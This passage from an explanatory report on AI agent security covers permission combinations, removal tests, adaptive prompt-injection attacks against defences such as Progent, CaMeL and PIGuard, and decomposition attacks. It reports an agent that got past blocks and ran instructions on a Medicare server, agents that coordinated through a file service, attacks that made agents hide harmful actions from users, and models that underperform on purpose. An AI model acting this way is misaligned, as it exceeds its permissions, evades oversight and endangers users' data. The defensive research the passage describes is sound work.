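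OpenAI says its model obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI doesn't mention this in its account, and investigators were still looking into it in late September. Both sides say there is no evidence that the model reached anyone's personal records.

The agent seems to have needed only one permission, the ability to send web requests (*w* in the office example). In an email to the government, OpenAI said that its model had submitted instructions through the site's public reporting page and gotten the server to run them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), this took no private account or password. The agent got the missing permission, the ability to run instructions on a government computer, from the server itself.

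How much skill this took is disputed. Albanese said the agent had found a way around blocks that had repeatedly stopped its requests. But Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that archived copies of the site's code directed visitors to an address that required no login. The agent may therefore have just followed the site's directions. Both accounts could be partly true if that address accepted instructions from anyone. Neither side had released the agent's activity logs by 25 September, when Martin's article appeared.

 

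If the site was open, the breach reveals more about web access than about the model's skill. Either way, someone reviewing the agent's permissions would have seen only a research agent that could use the web.

The agent also needed no planted instruction, because it was working on an ordinary research task. If the office assistant could leak the salaries without one, the first bracket of its original formula would disappear:

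Harm = *s* AND (*e* OR *w*)

The minimal harmful sets would be {*s*, *e*} and {*s*, *w*}, and the minimal blocking sets would be {*s*} and {*w*, *e*}. Removing *w* and *m* would keep out attackers' text, but it would no longer be enough, because the assistant could still send mail.

### When a few enforced boundaries are enough

A designer can enforce a few boundaries that every route to the harm would have to cross, instead of trying to list the routes. The closure calculation shows why this can work. Let *A* be a set of points that includes all the agent's permissions but not the harm, and suppose that no rule with all its inputs in *A* has an output outside *A*. The agent starts inside *A*, and each rule it applies gives it another point inside *A*, so it never reaches the harm. This holds even if the analyst has missed many rules that lead from one point in *A* to another.

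The analyst still needs a complete list, but only of the ways across the boundary, and that list can be much shorter than a list of tool chains. Suppose the assistant analyses salaries on a computer that has no network connection and can only show results on a screen. It can run any program and use its tools in any order, but the data can leave only through the employee who reads the screen. The undecidability theorem does not prevent this analysis, because the designer has to prove only one chosen system safe.

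Most agents need some connection to the outside. ThaiCERT passes on advice to allow only necessary outgoing connections and to use lists of approved addresses. This works only if the agent can't pass data on through an approved address. In the July incident, according to Fortune, the agents coordinated through one of OpenAI's own file-sharing services. Closing one route may also shift attacks to another, as the figures on read channels in AGATE's study suggest.

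The boundary must also withstand an attack by the agent itself. Zero Energy had many enforced boundaries, and GPT-6.2 Astra got past enough of them every time. Those boundaries were complex software that the models could send requests to for hours. A missing network cable gives an agent far less to attack than a filter does. A small program that accepts only a few fixed kinds of request is easier to check than a whole company network, though a skilled model may still find a flaw in it.

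Some tasks, such as answering the bank's question about pay, require sending information across the boundary, so the company has to allow this and control what gets sent. Other harms, such as losing documents, are easier to contain. If the company keeps a backup of its important documents that the agent can't change or delete, it can restore them even if the agent compresses, moves and deletes its own copies in any order.

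## How can one test that a broken combination stays broken?

Suppose the company removes *w* and *e* from the office assistant, which can then read mail and salary files but cannot use the web or send anything. On paper this breaks both minimal harmful sets, {*w*, *s*} and {*m*, *s*, *e*}. In practice the list may be missing a route, or the software may not enforce the removal. A removal test looks for both kinds of failure:

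1. Testers copy the system, fill it with invented salary figures, give the assistant all its permissions and show that the figures can reach an outsider.
2. They remove the chosen conditions and change nothing else.
3. An attacker who knows what they removed tries again, with as much time and skill as a real attacker could afford.

The testers should look for the figures at the receiving end rather than rely on the assistant's own report. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which most scenarios required the agent to do something harmful and hide it from the user in its final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times.

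### Why the harm has to happen first

If an attack never worked with the full set of permissions, its failure after the removal doesn't show that the removal stopped it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* when they tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. In AgentDojo's office suite, no attack succeeded with or without Progent. In a log they examined, the small model had read the planted instruction but carried on answering the user's question. They therefore based their comparison on the banking and Slack suites.

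Stronger models can cause the same problem. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the standard attack worked on an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3 percent of the time, so every defence added to that model looked nearly perfect.

AgentDojo has a partial remedy. It also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, to check that the agent can achieve it at all (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*). This check suits a test of permissions. If the assistant mails out the invented salary table when a tester tells it to, the permissions are sufficient for the harm, and nobody has to write a clever planted message first. If the model refuses, a script can make the same calls instead.

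The testers need to demonstrate each minimal harmful set separately, because an attack by mail doesn't show that the route through the website works. They can also restore the removed permissions one at a time. Restoring *w* should bring back the leak through {*w*, *s*}, and restoring *e* should bring back the one through {*m*, *s*, *e*}. If restoring *e* makes no difference, either the test is too weak or the company didn't need to remove *e*.

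*PACE* (2026) applies a similar design to safeguards, testing all eight combinations of three safeguards on 1,167 fixed cases. With no safeguards, attacks succeeded in 37.4 percent of the AgentDojo cases. Two of the safeguards each reduced this to zero on their own, while the third reduced it only to 33.3 percent. These cases can't show whether an agent needs both of the effective safeguards, because each one stopped every attack by itself.

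Switching off one safeguard can also expose a weakness in another that would otherwise go unnoticed. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its tag checks, its fixed plan should have stopped every attack that needed an extra tool call, but two got through. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the model had written a plan with a branch for each tool, so the file's author could choose which one the agent used.

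The testers also need to confirm that the agent can still do its tasks, because an agent that can't do anything passes every security test. In tests by Narisetty and colleagues, an agent under attack completed 45.2 percent of its tasks without Progent and 27.1 percent with it. Some attacks may have failed for the same reason the tasks did.

### Why a list of old attacks proves little

The third step calls for an attacker who adapts to the defence. Many researchers instead run a fixed list of attacks written before the defence existed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) showed how misleading that can be. It tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, using attacks adapted to each one.

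The attacker repeatedly proposes several attacks, scores how far each one gets, and uses the most promising to write the next batch. A program can do this with gradients (calculations of which small changes to the text would help most), reinforcement learning, or a language model that rewrites earlier attempts. People can do it too, and more than 500 took part in a competition with a $20,000 prize fund.

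| How the defence works | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Filters text with a separate model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filters text with a separate model | PIGuard | 71% |
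| Relies on a check the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | Succeeded every time |
| Relies on a check the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the check |

The rows are not a ranking, because the benchmarks differ and some of these defences are meant to stop a malicious user rather than a planted instruction. But the attacks succeeded far more often than the original results suggested. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2 percent, and the adaptive attack reached 96 percent. MELON's two figures show why the attacker in a removal test should know what has changed. On a selection of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants between them broke every one. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

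None of the 12 defences removes a permission. Each is designed either to make the model ignore hostile text or to detect the text before it does damage, so the results concern the condition "the model follows planted text". Given these results, Willison doubted in November 2025 that reliable defences of this kind would appear soon, and he recommended Meta's Rule of Two in the meantime.

Models have become much harder to attack since then, but new attacks still succeed where old ones fail. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) that attacks from the Gray Swan competition now work on recent Gemini models less than 1 percent of the time. They then built a stronger attacker, in which 16 agents work in teams, share notes and have up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The attacker tries to make the model perform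 a harmless but irrelevant tool call, such as logging someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66 of the scenarios. Three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in one.

Google's researchers had turned off the defences outside the model, so the product should resist attacks better. A model may also follow a harmless instruction but refuse a dangerous one. Even so, a company that tested only with the old attacks would badly underestimate what a determined attacker could get the model to do.

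### Do withdrawn permissions hold up better?

The evidence is thinner here, but it points that way. Narisetty and colleagues averaged their results over three AgentDojo suites:

| Condition | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% |
| Progent, attack written with Progent in mind | 2.6% |

A language model writes Progent's rules and can relax them while the agent works, so the adapted attack tried to persuade that model to allow more. This attack did worse than the standard one, perhaps because its gentler wording was also less persuasive to the agent. Narisetty and colleagues used one small model and one style of attack, and their company builds security tools of this type. Next, they would most like to see an attack that reaches its goal using only the calls the rules already allow.

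Ma and colleagues provide better evidence because their attacker, like Nasr's, improves its attempts by trial and error. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, five defences kept the standard attack's success rate low. The adaptive attack raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0 to 28.0 percent, and also raised it against three of the others. The exception was Progent, against which the adaptive attack succeeded 7.7 percent of the time. Defences that restrict what the agent can do generally held up better than those that inspect text, although some of them also blocked much ordinary work.

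Attack success also depended on how the user worded the request. With PIGuard in place, attacks succeeded 17.3 percent of the time when the user spelled out the whole task and 54.2 percent of the time when the user left the choice of action to whatever the agent read. A removal test for the office assistant should therefore include open-ended requests like "deal with this morning's mail" as well as precise ones.

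An attacker can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. In *RAISED* (2026), researchers trained an attacking program by rewarding its successes, but it never earned a reward against most of the models and defences, so it had nothing to learn from. They warn that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Hofer and colleagues found that some models with safety training refuse to write attacks. A removal test therefore needs to confirm that the attacker succeeds when the agent has the full set of permissions.

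### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and no attempt affects another. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this down to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the approximation is good when *p* is small. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be 1 percent. At that rate, if outsiders sent the assistant 1,000 hostile messages a month, about ten would cause leaks. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes 3,000 clean runs.

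Repeating an attack adds less information than trying a new one. On one part of AgentDojo's banking suite, Garby and colleagues tested 47 pairings of a task with an attack, running each three times, and no attack succeeded. They counted the 47 pairings rather than the 141 runs, which put the upper end of their interval for the true success rate at 7.6 percent. Treating all 141 runs as independent would have put it at about 2 percent, using the rule of three (3/141).

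Attempts on the same target are often far from independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where an attacker succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99 percent of the time. Some scenarios must be much harder than others, so the average success rate for one attempt is a poor guide to the rate for many.

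The formula treats *p* as fixed, so it fails when the attacker learns. An attacker who studies each failure can raise *p* with every attempt, which makes clean early runs little evidence about later ones. Kurakin and colleagues measured part of this effect with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target. The model resisted in 35 percent of scenarios when the attacking agents started each one without lessons from earlier scenarios, but in only 5 percent when they could save and reuse a strategy that had worked.

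A system with a perfect score can also fail against a stronger attacker. Three weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon in the same 100 scenarios, with up to 150 attempts at each, and none succeeded in any of them. The formula would put the true rate at no more than 3 percent. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded against itself in 13 scenarios with the same number of attempts, and in 34 with its full allowance. The 3 percent limit was valid only for the three weaker attackers.

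In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, participants succeeded in 0.5 percent of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, but they achieved 13 of the 37 harmful goals at least once. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A company with something worth stealing should care more about whether anyone can reach the goal at all than about the share of attempts that succeed, since an attacker who finds a working message can send it again.

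After a permission is withdrawn, testers learn more from trying every remaining tool, account and person the assistant can reach than from repeating one attack. If the software refuses a call to the mail tool once, it will normally refuse the same call 300 times. The uncertainty is about whether the assistant can cause the same harm by another route. If the test office has no payroll clerk, for example, no number of clean runs will test the route through the clerk.

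### Missing skill and missing permission

A company may decide that a combination is harmless because the model can't carry it out, for example because it can't find the flaw in the payroll server. Developers make this kind of claim, called an inability argument, in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They argue that the model could not cause the harm even if nothing stood in its way. To support this, testers usually choose tasks that are no harder than causing the harm, give the model good tools and plenty of help, and show that it still fails.

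A model's failure in such a test is convincing only if the testers enabled it to perform as well as it could. A poor prompt or a missing tool can hide a skill, and the model may underperform on purpose. The result also applies only to the model and tools tested. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed AISI's Zero Energy range, but GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in every run, so a company that had relied on the earlier result would have had to withdraw its argument.

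A test of a permission doesn't expire in the same way, because an assistant without *e* can't call the mail tool however clever it is. But the result depends on the software that enforces the removal. If a more skilled model could break that software, the company is still relying on an inability argument, which is now that the model can't get past the software's defences.

| The company relies on | It should repeat the test when |
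|---|---|
| The model lacking a skill | The model, its training or its tools change |
| The model resisting planted text | The model changes, or attackers get a better one |
| Software refusing a call | The permissions, tools or software change, or a model might be able to break the software |

The second row is easy to forget because a company can lose its protection without changing anything. Within 150 attempts per scenario, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 73 percent of scenarios when the attacker was a copy of itself and in 34 percent when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon. Of the five attacking models that Kurakin and colleagues compared in detail, Argon also had by far the highest score on a separate test of exploiting software flaws. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but a jump in published hacking scores would be a good reason to test again.

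A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around a model hold even if the model itself is trying to cause the harm. Its result therefore doesn't depend on the model's good intentions or its resistance to planted text.

### Does the verdict depend on how the steps are divided?

A system that blocks an attack in a test may still allow the same attack in smaller pieces. For example, if a filter stops any message that contains the salary table, an assistant could still leak the whole table by sending one employee's salary a day.

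Zhang and colleagues, who built AGATE, call the property that would rule this out decomposition invariance. For a fixed policy and a fixed effect to prevent, the system should reach the same verdict however someone divides the action into steps. If *a* and *b* are two series of steps, E is what a series brings about and V is the verdict on it, then:

E(*a*) = E(*b*) implies V(*a*) = V(*b*)

To keep a combination broken, a system has to observe every relevant step, remember the earlier ones, and recognise data after the agent has changed its form. AGATE's text matching failed to recognise data when an agent reworded what it had read. Zhang and colleagues describe decomposition invariance as a research objective and say their experiments do not prove it.

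Analysing standing permissions avoids the problem because their closure doesn't depend on how the agent divides its work. However, this approach also rules out honest uses of a harmful combination. Systems that judge actions as they happen are more permissive, which makes it harder to guarantee that a broken combination stays broken. Even with CaMeL, according to *SoK* (2026), an agent might combine several data flows that the rules allow individually. Garby and colleagues' noninterference proof comes closest to establishing the guarantee, because it covers every program in their language, however the program arranges its steps.

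Testers can at least look for counterexamples by taking an attack that worked with the full set of permissions, dividing it in different ways and checking whether the system blocks every version. One version that gets through refutes the property, but no number of blocked versions can prove it. Even if the order stays the same, a ten-step attack can be split between sessions in 2⁹ = 512 ways, not counting versions with reworded messages or substituted tools. It makes sense to start with divisions that pass data between sessions, agents or formats, because the system is most likely to lose track of the data there.
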